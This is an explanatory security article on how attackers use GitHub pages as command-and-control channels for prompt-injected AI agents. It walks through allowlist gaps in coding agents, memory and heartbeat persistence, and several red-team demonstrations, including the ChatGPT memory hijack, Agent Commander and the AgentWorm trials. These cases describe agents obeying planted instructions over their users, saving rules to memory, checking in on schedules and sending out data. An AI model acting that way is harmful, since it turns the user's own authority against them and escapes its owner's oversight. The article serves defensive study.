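# GitHub-Hosted Instructions as Command and Control for AI Agents

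## AI agents, planted instructions and command and control

GitHub is a website where programmers store, document and discuss code, and AI agents now read much of what people write there. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a code-hosting account. Almost anyone can publish text on GitHub, so an attacker can write instructions there and get somebody else's agent to read them. If the agent keeps returning to the page, the attacker can change what the agent does by editing the page.

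Security professionals call this kind of channel command and control, or C2. An attacker uses it to keep sending orders to a system that is already compromised. Malware has used C2 for decades, sometimes through GitHub, which most company networks allow because their developers need it. With AI agents, the orders can be in plain English, and the system following them is an assistant that its owner set up on purpose.

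### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps an ordinary program around the model and runs the two in a loop. The program first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will take into account at this step, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as to open a bug report or run tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and passes it all back to the model. A long task can repeat this loop dozens of times.

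The problem arises when the program adds the tool's result to the model's context. If the tool fetched a web page, the text of that page now sits alongside the user's request. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that both instructions and data reach the model in one stream of tokens, the fragments of words it processes, and that the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. Developers label the parts and train models to give more weight to the user than to a fetched page. But the labels are themselves part of the stream, and the preference is learned in training rather than enforced by the model's design.

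Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them because the program has combined the visitor's text with its own commands. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) recount that the programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. They think the analogy has misled people. Programmers can stop an SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Nobody has an equally dependable fix for language models, which are useful because they take in free text and work out what to do about it. An SQL injection also does the same thing every time and mostly stays within the database, while a prompt injection may work on one run and fail on the next, and can affect anything the application can access.

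### Indirect prompt injection in three steps

In the earliest prompt injections, the attacker was the user, who typed prompts into a chatbot to make it misbehave. In indirect prompt injection, which appeared in 2023, the attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for the user, who becomes the victim.

First the attacker plants the text somewhere an agent is likely to look, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or a bug report. This usually doesn't require a break-in, because these places are meant to accept text from strangers. On GitHub the attacker can also use hidden text, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives in the raw source. A maintainer's agent can therefore read text in a bug report that the maintainer doesn't see.

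The agent then reads the planted instructions during its ordinary work. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

Finally, the agent acts with its user's authority. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Nakibly and Babo note that agents on GitHub often have a token (a digital key) that lets them change a project's code, or shell access to a machine that also stores the project's passwords. When an agent uses its token to do what an attacker wants, GitHub receives a request with a valid key.

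The attack can still fail at this last step, because the model may ignore the planted text or refuse to follow it. Brodt and colleagues therefore treat an injection as only a foothold. It gets the attacker's text into the context, but whether anything follows depends on the instructions it contains. They make an exception for instructions that the model would carry out under benign conditions anyway. This exception is wide for a coding agent, whose job is mostly running commands, downloading files and posting comments.

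### Who writes what on GitHub

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Its README file introduces the project to visitors. An issue is a bug report or a request, a pull request is a proposed change to the code, and people can comment on both. GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. For example, opening an issue can start a job that runs an AI agent on a fresh machine.

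Nakibly and Babo sort the agents used on GitHub by role. Triage agents label and prioritise new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. CI agents (for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code) run inside GitHub Actions jobs with access to a shell. Coding agents write code changes, either on their own or with a developer. What an attacker can do to each agent depends on who can write the text it reads.

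| Surface | Who can write to it | Whose agent usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository file, including the README | The project's maintainers; outsiders only if a maintainer accepts their change | Visitors' agents, such as a coding assistant whose user wants to try the project; also the maintainers' coding agents |
| Issue | On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account | The maintainers' triage and coding agents |
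| Pull request | On a public repository, in general anyone with an account | The maintainers' review, CI and coding agents |
| Comment | In general, anyone with an account who can see the repository | The maintainers' agents, when they read the discussion |
| Actions job | Maintainers define the job; an outsider can often set it off and supply text that it processes | The maintainers' own agent, running inside the job |

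So a README mostly endangers visitors, and the attack works only if someone who controls the project is willing to harm them. Issues, pull requests and comments can endanger the project itself, because strangers write them and the project's own agents read them.

The table describes an attacker who contributes to someone else's project. An attacker can also create a repository for free and, as its maintainer, write to every surface and change any file at any time. This is better suited to an attacker who wants to keep changing the instructions. In someone else's project, the attacker can still edit an issue after posting it, but the project's maintainer can delete it.

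### Command and control before agents

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes command and control as the stage at which an adversary communicates with compromised systems to control them. Ordinarily, the attacker first needs a foothold, usually malware running on the victim's machine. The malware sends the attacker's server a request for new orders, called a check-in or beacon. The server replies with an order or with nothing. The malware carries out any order and sends back the result.

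Most check-ins with a command-and-control server return no command. CyberDefenders' *Command and Control (C2)*, a glossary entry from a security-training company, gives the example of a machine that contacts its server about once a minute. It receives two empty replies, then a longer one containing a command, which it carries out a second later. No single request looks alarming, so defenders look for the repetition. They can also check the destination, since an office computer that contacts an unknown server every minute around the clock is worth investigating.

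Attackers respond by putting the orders somewhere unremarkable. In espionage, a dead drop is a place where one person leaves a package for another to collect without meeting. In computer security, it is a page on a legitimate service where malware collects orders or the address of its control server. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* (2020) uses a narrower term, "dead drop resolver", for a page that only gives the address. Its examples include the 2023 attack on the telephone-software company 3CX, in which the malware got the address of its control server from icon files in a GitHub repository.

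The arrangement can be hard to shut down. Recorded Future's *Flying Under the Radar* (2024), a threat-intelligence report on how conventional malware abuses GitHub, describes a program called Drokbk that searches GitHub for a repository by name and reads the server's address from its README. If GitHub closes the account, the operators can carry on by opening another and giving a repository the same name.

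An agent can replace the malware in this scheme, and in one respect it makes the attacker's work easier. Malware needs code to extract the command from the page, so the page has to follow a format that the code expects. An agent can take the command from an ordinary paragraph, and READMEs are full of paragraphs that tell the reader what to do.

Brodt and colleagues use the name promptware for prompt injections that work in several stages, like malware. They set two conditions for C2 over promptware. The planted instructions must persist beyond the session in which they arrived, so that the attacker does not have to inject the agent again each time. The application must also fetch untrusted text from the internet, so that the attacker can change the instructions after planting them.

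Few attacks have met both conditions. Brodt and colleagues chart thirty-six incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and they mark C2 in only two: a 2024 demonstration in which ChatGPT fetched instructions from GitHub issues, and an attack on Microsoft's Copilot published in January 2026. In two further cases, the agent installed conventional malware, which then contacted its own server. They do not count those as C2 over promptware, which seems right, because by that point the attacker is commanding the malware and the agent has only installed it.

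### Four uses of GitHub in an attack

"The attackers used GitHub" can therefore mean different things. GitHub can serve as a lure, a one-time store for a payload (the file or text that carries out the attack), an ongoing source of instructions, or a return channel for sending data or results from the agent to the attacker. Only the ongoing source of instructions is C2 in the strict sense.

An invented example shows all four. A bakery uses an agent to maintain its website. A prankster who wants only to cause mild confusion publishes a repository of free website templates for bakeries.

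The repository begins as a lure. The prankster gives it a tidy README and many stars, GitHub's version of likes, so that it attracts attention and looks trustworthy. When the baker asks the agent to find a nice template, the agent finds this one. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a taxonomy of abuse on GitHub, lists methods that real attackers use at this stage: fake stars, stuffed keywords, names that differ by a letter from a popular project's, and automatic trivial updates that make an abandoned repository look busy. In 2022 work summarised by Recorded Future, researchers at Leiden University found thousands of repositories that offered fake demonstrations of software flaws, some of which contained malware.

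Next the repository serves as a store. The README recommends a header image, and the agent downloads a drawing of a duck and puts it on the bakery's home page. Because the agent fetches the file only once, the duck would stay there even if the prankster deleted the repository that evening, but the prankster also has no way to change the image afterwards. Recorded Future found that conventional malware uses GitHub most often for payload delivery. A planted instruction that an agent reads and obeys only once also falls into this category, however much harm it does.

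The README also suggests that the agent add a line to its own notes, an instruction to check a page in the repository each morning for advice on the greeting of the day. The agent adds it. On Monday the page recommends French, and the bakery's website says *bonjour*. On Tuesday the prankster edits the page, and the website greets customers in Welsh. This is C2, with the line in the notes as the foothold and the morning visit as the check-in. The prankster changes the agent's behaviour by editing the page, without contacting the bakery again. If GitHub removes the page, the greetings stop changing, but the line stays in the notes, and a new page at the same address would start the changes again.

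A return channel gives the prankster a way to hear back from the agent. For example, the page could also ask the agent to comment on an issue in the repository each morning with the number of visitors who clicked on the duck, which would send data out of the bakery. Return channels and standing orders can exist without each other. A single injected instruction could produce a single comment, and the prankster can check which language the bakery's website is in just by opening it.

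MITRE ATT&CK has separate command-and-control entries for services that only carry commands and services that also carry the results. Conventional malware has used GitHub in both ways. SLUB, a backdoor that the security company Trend Micro described in 2019, read its commands from a snippet of text on GitHub and posted the output to a private channel on Slack, the workplace chat service. Every infected machine read the same snippet, so the operators could not send a command to just one victim. In a campaign from January 2022, the North Korean group Lazarus used GitHub for the whole exchange. Its malware fetched modules from one directory of a repository and uploaded the results to another. Blocking Slack would have stopped SLUB from returning results but not from receiving commands, and it would have had no effect on the Lazarus malware.

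## Why a trusted platform passes a domain filter

The prankster's page of greetings works only if the bakery's network lets the agent reach it. Many organisations use an egress filter to limit which outside addresses a system may contact. A strict filter allows only the addresses on a list, called an allowlist. If the prankster kept the greetings on a private server, the filter would block the agent's first visit, because nobody at the bakery would have listed that server. But the agent needs GitHub to work on the website, so GitHub is on the allowlist.

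### What the filter can see

To open a page on GitHub, the agent's machine first looks up the numeric address of github.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to that address and starts to set up encryption. One server can host many websites, so the machine's opening message includes the site's name, normally unencrypted. The machine requests a particular page only after the two sides have agreed on encryption keys, so the path, which is the part of a web address after the domain name, is encrypted.

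A network filter can read the domain name in the DNS lookup and again in the connection's opening message. It can also record the time of the connection and roughly how much data passed. It can't read the path or the text of the page unless the organisation decrypts the traffic. This requires installing the organisation's own certificate on the agent's machine, so that the machine accepts the filter in GitHub's place. The filter then decrypts each request, inspects it, encrypts it again and sends it on.

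Suppose the bakery doesn't decrypt, and its agent makes three requests to github.com in one morning.

| What the agent requests | Name in the DNS lookup | Name in the opening message | Path, hidden by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library (reusable code) that the website needs for resizing images | github.com | github.com | A download in the library's repository |
| A bug report about the library, written by a stranger | github.com | github.com | An issue in the library's repository |
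| The greeting of the day | github.com | github.com | A file in the prankster's repository |

A domain rule checks only the domain name, which is the same in every row, so it must allow or refuse all three requests together. Shortening the allowlist doesn't help as long as github.com stays on it.

If the filter decrypted traffic, it could tell the prankster's repository from the library's. It would still have trouble blocking the stranger's bug report, which is in the library's repository, because a rule that permits everything in that repository also permits whatever strangers post there.

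NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes the default policy for running coding agents in its sandbox, a restricted environment. The sandbox decrypts traffic to github.com and allows only the requests that Git, the standard program for copying and updating repositories, makes when it downloads code. This would keep out the bug report, but the agent could still copy the prankster's repository as easily as the library's, because the rule allows downloads from any repository. The policy also lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contact raw.githubusercontent.com, where GitHub serves individual files as plain text. The sandbox passes that traffic through without decrypting it.

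### The cost of blocking GitHub

Governments have run into the same problem on a larger scale. In December 2014 Russia's communications regulator wanted to suppress copies of one text on GitHub. Internet providers couldn't single out the pages in encrypted traffic, so several blocked the whole site. In October 2016 Turkey blocked GitHub for about eighteen hours after a leak of a minister's emails. Homebrew, which many programmers use to install other programs, and other software that relied on GitHub started to report errors.

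A company that blocks GitHub on its own network does similar damage to its developers. PromptArmor, a security vendor, finds that people put GitHub on their agents' allowlists so that the agents can copy repositories, download dependencies (outside code a project needs) and fetch single files, but notes that anyone can publish there. Anthropic says that behind a firewall that blocks GitHub, its Claude Science product can't install packages published as GitHub releases, import skills (sets of instructions for the agent) from repositories, or download or upload code with Git.

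Some coding agents can't start without GitHub, so a company that uses them can hardly block it. Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant, requires users to sign in through the GitHub website. According to GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its reference on Copilot's network addresses, a company that blocks GitHub more broadly locks its users out of Copilot even if it permits every address specific to Copilot.

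### What malware had already shown

Attackers exploited this gap well before agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK lists the practice as technique T1102, Web Service. Its entry for one-way communication, where the service carries only commands, is the closest match to hosted instructions.

MITRE ATT&CK gives several reasons why attackers like popular services. Machines on the victim's network were probably contacting the service before the break-in, so a few more connections don't stand out. The service usually encrypts its traffic, including the attacker's messages. A dead drop can also keep the control server's address out of the malware. An analyst who takes apart a captured copy may find only a link to a public page, and the operators can switch servers by editing that page.

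The hacking group APT41 has used GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Microsoft's TechNet forum for dead drops. In one campaign it kept updating its posts on two technical forums with new pointers. A more recent worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread through software packages in 2026. It automatically creates public GitHub repositories and stores the addresses of reserve servers in them. The worm finds the addresses by searching GitHub's records of code changes, so it doesn't depend on one particular page staying up.

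The standard remedies were not designed for AI agents that take instructions from GitHub. MITRE suggests using a web proxy to block services that the organisation hasn't authorised, but a software company has authorised GitHub. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Web Service* (2025) recommends checking network connection records for a process that visits a common web service, from a list of domains the defender supplies, to retrieve disguised pointers to a second server. This can work on an accountant's computer, where an unfamiliar program contacting GitHub looks odd. On a developer's machine, the program may be an agent that the developer installed to contact GitHub, and the attacker doesn't need to disguise instructions written in ordinary English.

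### The Stargazers Ghost Network

People also trust GitHub, and at least one group has profited from that trust. *Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) describes an operation that distributed other criminals' malware through GitHub for a fee. Terefos, a researcher at the security company Check Point, estimated that the operation had more than 3,000 active accounts and, in a short period of monitoring, found over 2,200 malicious repositories where those accounts had been active. The accounts starred and copied the repositories to make them look popular. Some of the accounts seem to have belonged to real users whose passwords the group had obtained.

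The repositories advertised products such as tools for gaining Twitch or Instagram followers, with a download link in the README. In January 2024, one campaign infected more than 1,300 people in under four days with a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Terefos estimated that the group had earned about $100,000 in total.

The group also split the work across accounts to survive bans. One account owned the page with the link, another edited the link, and a third hosted the malware. GitHub usually banned the hosting account first. The group then put the malware under a new account and changed the link on the page, which was usually still online with all its stars. In one repository, Terefos counted six link changes in two weeks.

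In the bakery example's terms, these repositories were lures and stores. The group didn't use them to send continuing orders to infected machines, and no AI agents were involved. But the group could change what the next visitor downloaded by editing one line of a README, without changing the page's address or losing its reputation. An attacker who posts instructions for an agent gets the same benefit, and doesn't need stars if the agent already has the address.

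### The allowlists that come with agents

An agent often has its own filter, separate from the company's. Early versions of ChatGPT's browsing tool relied on a check called url_safe. According to Tenable, another security company, the function sent any address that appeared in the chat to ChatGPT's backend, which returned whether it was safe. Because the check received the full address, including the path, it could in principle have evaluated individual pages. In practice it approved every address on some domains, and Tenable's researchers bypassed it.

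Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, a post on a security research blog, describes the 2024 demonstration in which ChatGPT collected orders from GitHub issues. The researcher had been looking for a site that would pass the url_safe domain filter, and chose GitHub because it was among the domains the filter accepted.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different check, aimed at web addresses that carry stolen data. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an agent can leak a password just by requesting an address that contains it. OpenAI says its Safe Url mechanism is designed to detect when ChatGPT would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm, or blocks the request. But a request for a fixed public page on GitHub needn't contain anything from the conversation, and nothing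 in OpenAI's description suggests that Safe Url would stop an agent from fetching instructions there.

#### Copilot

GitHub's Copilot coding agent works behind a firewall with a default allowlist. In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* reported that this list began with the local machine, github.com, and all of githubusercontent.com. The security firm's researchers found the list in the log of a Copilot run. So they could keep the script for a backdoor experiment in an ordinary repository, and Copilot could download it without any change to the settings.

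The month before, GitHub (2025) had begun letting repository owners add hosts, drop GitHub's recommended list for a tighter configuration, or turn the firewall off. According to GitHub's current documentation, these options remain and the recommended list is still on by default. A rule for a domain also allows its subdomains. An administrator can instead enter a full web address, which limits Copilot to that path and the paths below it.

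GitHub publishes its current list in full, and the list already has such narrow rules for other hosts. Any Google Cloud customer can publish files on storage.googleapis.com, so GitHub allows only particular folders there, such as the one with packages for the Dart programming language. The list has no such restriction for GitHub's own githubusercontent.com, so Copilot can still fetch a public file from anyone's repository by default. The published list doesn't include github.com by itself, but this may not be a real change since 2025, because the firewall also has a set of GitHub hosts that it always allows.

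GitHub presents the firewall mainly as protection against code and secrets leaking out. GitHub says it applies only to programs that Copilot starts through its shell tool, so it doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools). GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

#### Codex

OpenAI's cloud coding agent, Codex, has a stricter default. Each task has a setup phase, which can use the network to install what the project needs, and an agent phase, which runs offline unless the user enables access. The difficulty arises when the user enables access and chooses the preset list called "Common dependencies".

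Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* examined that list in 2025, when it had 71 domains. One was azure.com, which belongs to Microsoft's cloud service. Customers who rent a machine there can give it a name that ends in azure.com, and the filter accepted any such name. The researcher rented a machine and placed an instruction in a GitHub issue. When Codex worked on the issue, it installed conventional malware, which connected to the rented machine and ran commands from it. OpenAI received the report on 10 June 2025 and closed it the same day as "Not Applicable".

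Embrace The Red recommends allowing only the exact domains that the agent needs. That would have prevented the Azure connection, because the rented machine had its own domain name, which nobody would have listed. It protects much less against files on GitHub, where the attacker's file and the library can be on the same domain.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the current documentation, still lists internet access as off by default. The preset domain list still has 71 entries, including azure.com, github.com and githubusercontent.com. Users can also restrict Codex to request types meant for reading, which blocks the usual ways of uploading data. But an agent receives its commands by reading a page, which the restriction still allows. OpenAI warns about the danger, and its example of a prompt injection is an instruction in a GitHub issue.

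OpenAI says it lets its own staff's Codex agents reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This should catch a newly registered domain, but not a new page on GitHub if GitHub is an expected destination, as it would be in most software companies.

#### Claude Code and others

Anthropic lets cloud sessions of Claude Code reach a long list of domains by default, including github.com, raw.githubusercontent.com and Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text. It also sends GitHub operations through a separate proxy, which is more selective than a domain rule. The proxy answers requests to GitHub's programming interface (API) only for repositories attached to the session. It applies the same restriction to downloads of a repository's source archive, even when the repository is public.

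If the bakery's agent ran there with only the bakery's own repository attached, the proxy would block it from downloading the image library's source archive or requesting the stranger's bug report through the API. The agent could still read the greeting of the day if the prankster had saved it as a file in a public repository. Anthropic explains that such files come through raw.githubusercontent.com, which the GitHub proxy doesn't handle and the default list permits. The agent could probably also get the library from one of the package registries on the same list.

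Other products have similar lists. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, offers a "Common dependencies" level that allows github.com, githubusercontent.com, azure.com and amazonaws.com, the domain of Amazon's cloud. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, by default allows only what GitHub's *Network Permissions* calls basic infrastructure. If an administrator adds github.com, the rule also allows its subdomains. GitHub's example of what this allows includes raw.githubusercontent.com, although that is a separate domain.

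By default, Copilot and Claude Code's cloud sessions can read strangers' public files on GitHub, while Codex can't until someone turns on its internet access. If the user does so with the preset list of allowed domains, Codex has much the same access as the other two. The vendors chose these lists so that agents could install software, and a lot of software is on GitHub.

### What the attacker gains and gives up

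How much an attacker gains from GitHub depends on the filter. If an agent can contact any address, a rented server would also work, and GitHub mainly saves the attacker some money and makes the traffic look ordinary. Under an allowlist, using GitHub can determine whether the attack works at all, because even a short list of essential domains blocks the attacker's own server but probably not GitHub.

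The attacker also does not need to run a server. A GitHub account is free, GitHub keeps the page online and encrypts the connection, and its domain has a reputation that a newly registered domain lacks.

In return, the attacker has to work in public. If an agent can read the page without logging in, so can an investigator who learns the address. Git also keeps dated versions of each file. Terefos used such a record to list when the ghost network changed its links, to the second. An attacker can erase this evidence by deleting the repository, so investigators need to copy it first.

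GitHub can also close the account. The ghost network kept operating despite closures because the page that visitors saw usually stayed up longer than the account that hosted the malware. An agent with only one address in its notes, like the bakery's, is easier to cut off, at least until the attacker restores the page.

Finally, GitHub keeps the server logs, so an attacker can't read them. On a private server, the attacker could use the logs to see each check-in and to collect stolen data hidden in the address that the agent requests. In Embrace The Red's ChatGPT demonstration, GitHub worked for delivering instructions, but only Microsoft, which owns GitHub, could inspect the logs of ChatGPT's requests. To get data out, the researcher had to use a different service that also passed url_safe and let its customers read their own logs.

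## How one injection becomes a standing channel

The bakery's agent meets both conditions that Brodt and colleagues set for C2 over promptware: persistence and the fetching of untrusted text. The line in its notes provides persistence, so the prankster doesn't have to fool the agent again every day. The prankster can also send new instructions through the agent's morning visits; without those visits, the agent would keep greeting customers in French.

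### From a fixed payload to a changeable one

Many attacks meet only the first condition. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration against Google Assistant in which researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The invitation stayed in the calendar, so the assistant could read it again later. But the researchers had fixed the instructions when they wrote the invitation, and the assistant never fetched new ones.

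With C2, the planted text needs little more than an address and a reason to visit it. The attacker can leave the page harmless for weeks, write the real order when there is something worth stealing, and reword it if the agent refuses. One edit reaches every agent that visits the page. This also makes an investigation harder, because someone who finds the planted text learns where the agent got its orders but still has to work out what was on the page at the time.

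C2 is the fifth of seven stages in Brodt and colleagues' promptware kill chain. The bakery's agent goes through only some of those stages.

| Stage | What happens | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | The agent reads the README |
| 2. Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | Unnecessary, because a greeting is harmless |
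| 3. Reconnaissance | The model finds out which tools, files and data it can reach | Skipped |
| 4. Persistence | The instructions survive the session | The agent adds the line to its notes |
| 5. Command and control | The agent fetches new orders | The agent visits the page each morning |
| 6. Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | Skipped |
| 7. Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Customers read Welsh |

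C2 depends on persistence, but an attacker can reach the last stage without C2, and most do. Brodt and colleagues found no persistence in the three attacks they chart from 2023. About half of the attacks from 2024 on had it, but only two in the whole collection reached C2, where the agent returns for more instructions.

No attack in the collection covered more than five stages. The paper is inconsistent about how many covered at least four: the abstract gives at least twenty-one, the table adds up to twenty-two, and the introduction gives at least fifteen, which matches the table's figure for 2025 and 2026 alone. On any of these counts, longer attacks have become more common, but most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations. A researcher who has already shown that an agent leaks passwords has little reason to build a C2 system as well, so the collection may understate what a determined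 attacker could do. We also can't tell from it how often criminals try these attacks.

### Memory, files and schedules

Planted instructions can survive in places such as a mailbox or a calendar, where they take effect again only when the agent looks up something related. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence. Retrieval-independent persistence is stronger because the instructions get into the application's long-term memory, which the application adds to the context of every conversation. ChatGPT's memories and the "saved information" in Google's Gemini work this way.

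*Zombie Agents* (2026) gives a simple formula for how a web page gets into an agent's memory:

$$M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j)$$

Here $M_j$ is the memory before session $j$, $C_j$ is the record of everything the agent did and read in that session, and $F_M$ is the procedure that selects what to keep. If the agent opened an attacker's page, the page's text is part of $C_j$, so the attacker has supplied some of the input to $F_M$. The attack still fails if $F_M$ discards the text. If $F_M$ keeps it, some agents append it to a running record of recent material, from which it presumably drops out once enough new material has arrived. Others store it in a searchable database and retrieve it when a later question resembles it.

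The attacker can do all this without seeing how the agent responds. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which targets the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code, assumes an attacker who can only publish text. Like the prankster, this attacker can't question the agent, see its answers, or reach its memory or settings.

Newer agents also keep their own operating rules in ordinary text files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. One file sets out the agent's procedures and another its personality. OpenClaw loads both at the start of every session without checking who wrote their contents. An agent that can edit these files can therefore write an outsider's text into them, giving it the same standing as the owner's.

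A memory or rules file has no effect until someone starts a session, but a scheduled task runs even when the owner is away. An agent with a schedule can therefore check for new instructions at regular intervals, much as malware does.

### Remote control of ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, met both conditions in 2024 with ChatGPT, which could already browse the web and save notes about its user. He presented the result at Black Hat Europe, a security conference.

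The attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue. ChatGPT followed the instructions in the issue and saved a standing rule in its long-term memory. Embrace The Red notes that a website, an image or a PDF could have delivered the same instructions. The attacker needed the user's unwitting help only once, because ChatGPT then loaded the rule from memory into each new conversation.

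The rule required ChatGPT to visit GitHub for further instructions. Rehberger had planned one visit a day, but for the demonstration he made ChatGPT visit more often, whenever the user opened a new conversation or typed a greeting.

ChatGPT cached the pages it fetched, so it would not have seen an attacker's edits when it revisited the same address. Rehberger therefore put each instruction in a new GitHub issue. GitHub numbers issues in sequence, and ChatGPT used its memory to keep track of which number came next. Like the prankster, Rehberger could keep giving the agent new instructions over time, though he did so by publishing a series of pages instead of editing one.

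The first order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Later orders added more false facts, until ChatGPT had on record that its user was called Neo, lived in the Matrix and was 102 years old. Another GitHub issue then had ChatGPT call its image tool and draw a picture based on these memories, which the user hadn't asked for. The attacker had started one of ChatGPT's tools from a GitHub page and built one order on the results of earlier ones.

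Rehberger could send instructions through GitHub, but he couldn't read its server logs, so he needed a separate weakness to get data back. A leak he had used before no longer worked, because in September 2024 OpenAI had extended the url_safe check to the Mac and iPhone apps, which had lacked it. He used the logs of another approved service instead.

Embrace The Red documents the attack with screenshots, which show that the whole chain could work on a widely used product. It gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would have worked on a stranger's account.

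Rehberger reported the attack to OpenAI in early October 2024. He recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before saving a memory, and that it stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text had entered the conversation. He also asked OpenAI to revisit url_safe.

### What OpenAI has changed since

The best-documented change was to how data got out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025 and that this stopped the attacks from the Black Hat talk.

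OpenAI explained in January 2026 that the check relies on a crawler, which records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address, so the address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, though he expects attackers can still leak small amounts of data.

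The same check may also make it harder to deliver orders through numbered issues, since the crawler may not have seen a new issue's address. But OpenAI doesn't claim this benefit, and editing an old GitHub page doesn't change its address.

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT's use of its memory in two ways, according to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware on a later attack. ChatGPT could no longer use its memory in a chat where it had already used Connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail and GitHub. It also couldn't open an attacker's web address stored in memory, a restriction that would have stopped Rehberger's check-ins.

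Radware nevertheless found a way to plant a rule through a shared file. The rule made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker, and follow its instructions, before answering each message. The user's mailbox stored the attacker's instructions, as GitHub had in 2024. Brodt and colleagues classify the attack as persistence without C2, and Radware doesn't describe changing the instructions. But an attacker who can send one email can usually send another, so the attack is close to C2. Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

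By November 2025, ChatGPT was handing web browsing to a separate model, SearchGPT. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), SearchGPT can't see the user's memories, which makes it harder for a web page to reach them directly. Web pages could still affect memory, though. SecurityWeek reports that Tenable's researchers could use prompt injection to add an instruction to ChatGPT's memory.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode, which Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes as a defence against data theft. It limits browsing to cached pages, so ChatGPT can't fetch the live version of a page after an attacker edits it. Caching was already a nuisance to Rehberger in 2024. A cached page can still contain an injection, however, and OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that the setting doesn't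 change memory or affect network access in Codex. Willison (2026) infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

OpenAI has therefore closed the return route that Rehberger demonstrated and, according to Radware, the route from memory to an attacker's page. There is much weaker evidence that OpenAI has stopped injected text from getting into memory, since Radware and Tenable both got text in a year after Rehberger's report.

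### Agents that check in on their own

Rehberger returned to the idea in March 2026, using agents that could do far more than ChatGPT could in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes his control server for hijacked agents. He typed orders in plain English into a dashboard, and the agents collected them from the server. GitHub played no part in delivering the orders.

He hijacked OpenClaw and two similar agents, NanoClaw and Kimi Claw. OpenClaw acted on a malicious email without its owner doing anything. NanoClaw was hijacked when it visited a website, and Kimi Claw when it analysed a document its user had asked about.

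OpenClaw's heartbeat feature runs the agent every thirty minutes by default to work through the instructions in a text file. Rehberger's injection added an instruction in that file to visit his server, which gave him up to forty-eight check-ins a day. OpenClaw can finish a heartbeat without messaging its owner, so the owner may not notice. Its documentation also mentions running heartbeats on a cheaper model, and Rehberger points out that a weaker model is less likely to recognise the attack.

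NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injection created a scheduled task instead. Rehberger found this agent especially easy to hijack. By default, it used a very old model, which he thought was Claude Sonnet 3.5.

The orders could be broad. In one case, Rehberger asked OpenClaw to open the Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to the server. An operator of conventional malware would normally need a program for each step, or a series of commands. The agent worked out the steps itself and used the email access its owner had given it.

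Agent Commander's server both sent orders and received files. A public GitHub page could deliver the orders, because the agent only has to read text, but the page can't accept a screenshot from a visitor who isn't logged in.

### Measured success in AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues report success rates, which Rehberger's demonstrations lack. They built a worm, an attack that spreads by itself between systems, and tested it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network.

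The worm is text that gets an agent to copy it into the agent's file of operating procedures. OpenClaw loads this file at the start of every session, and the agent then carries out the worm's task. The agent also passes the text on to other agents in shared chats. In one version, the task is to fetch and follow instructions from a web address the attacker controls. The attacker can change those instructions without infecting the agent again. This meets Brodt and colleagues' definition of C2, though again without GitHub.

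To spread the worm, an infected agent could send its target a link to a web page, recommend an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or paste the worm's text into a chat message. Zhang and colleagues ran each of these three routes fifty times on each of five language models, for a total of 750 trials of the C2 version. A trial counted as a success only if the worm got into the procedures file, the agent fetched and followed the attacker's instructions after a restart, and the agent then tried to pass the worm on. This happened in 57 per cent of trials.

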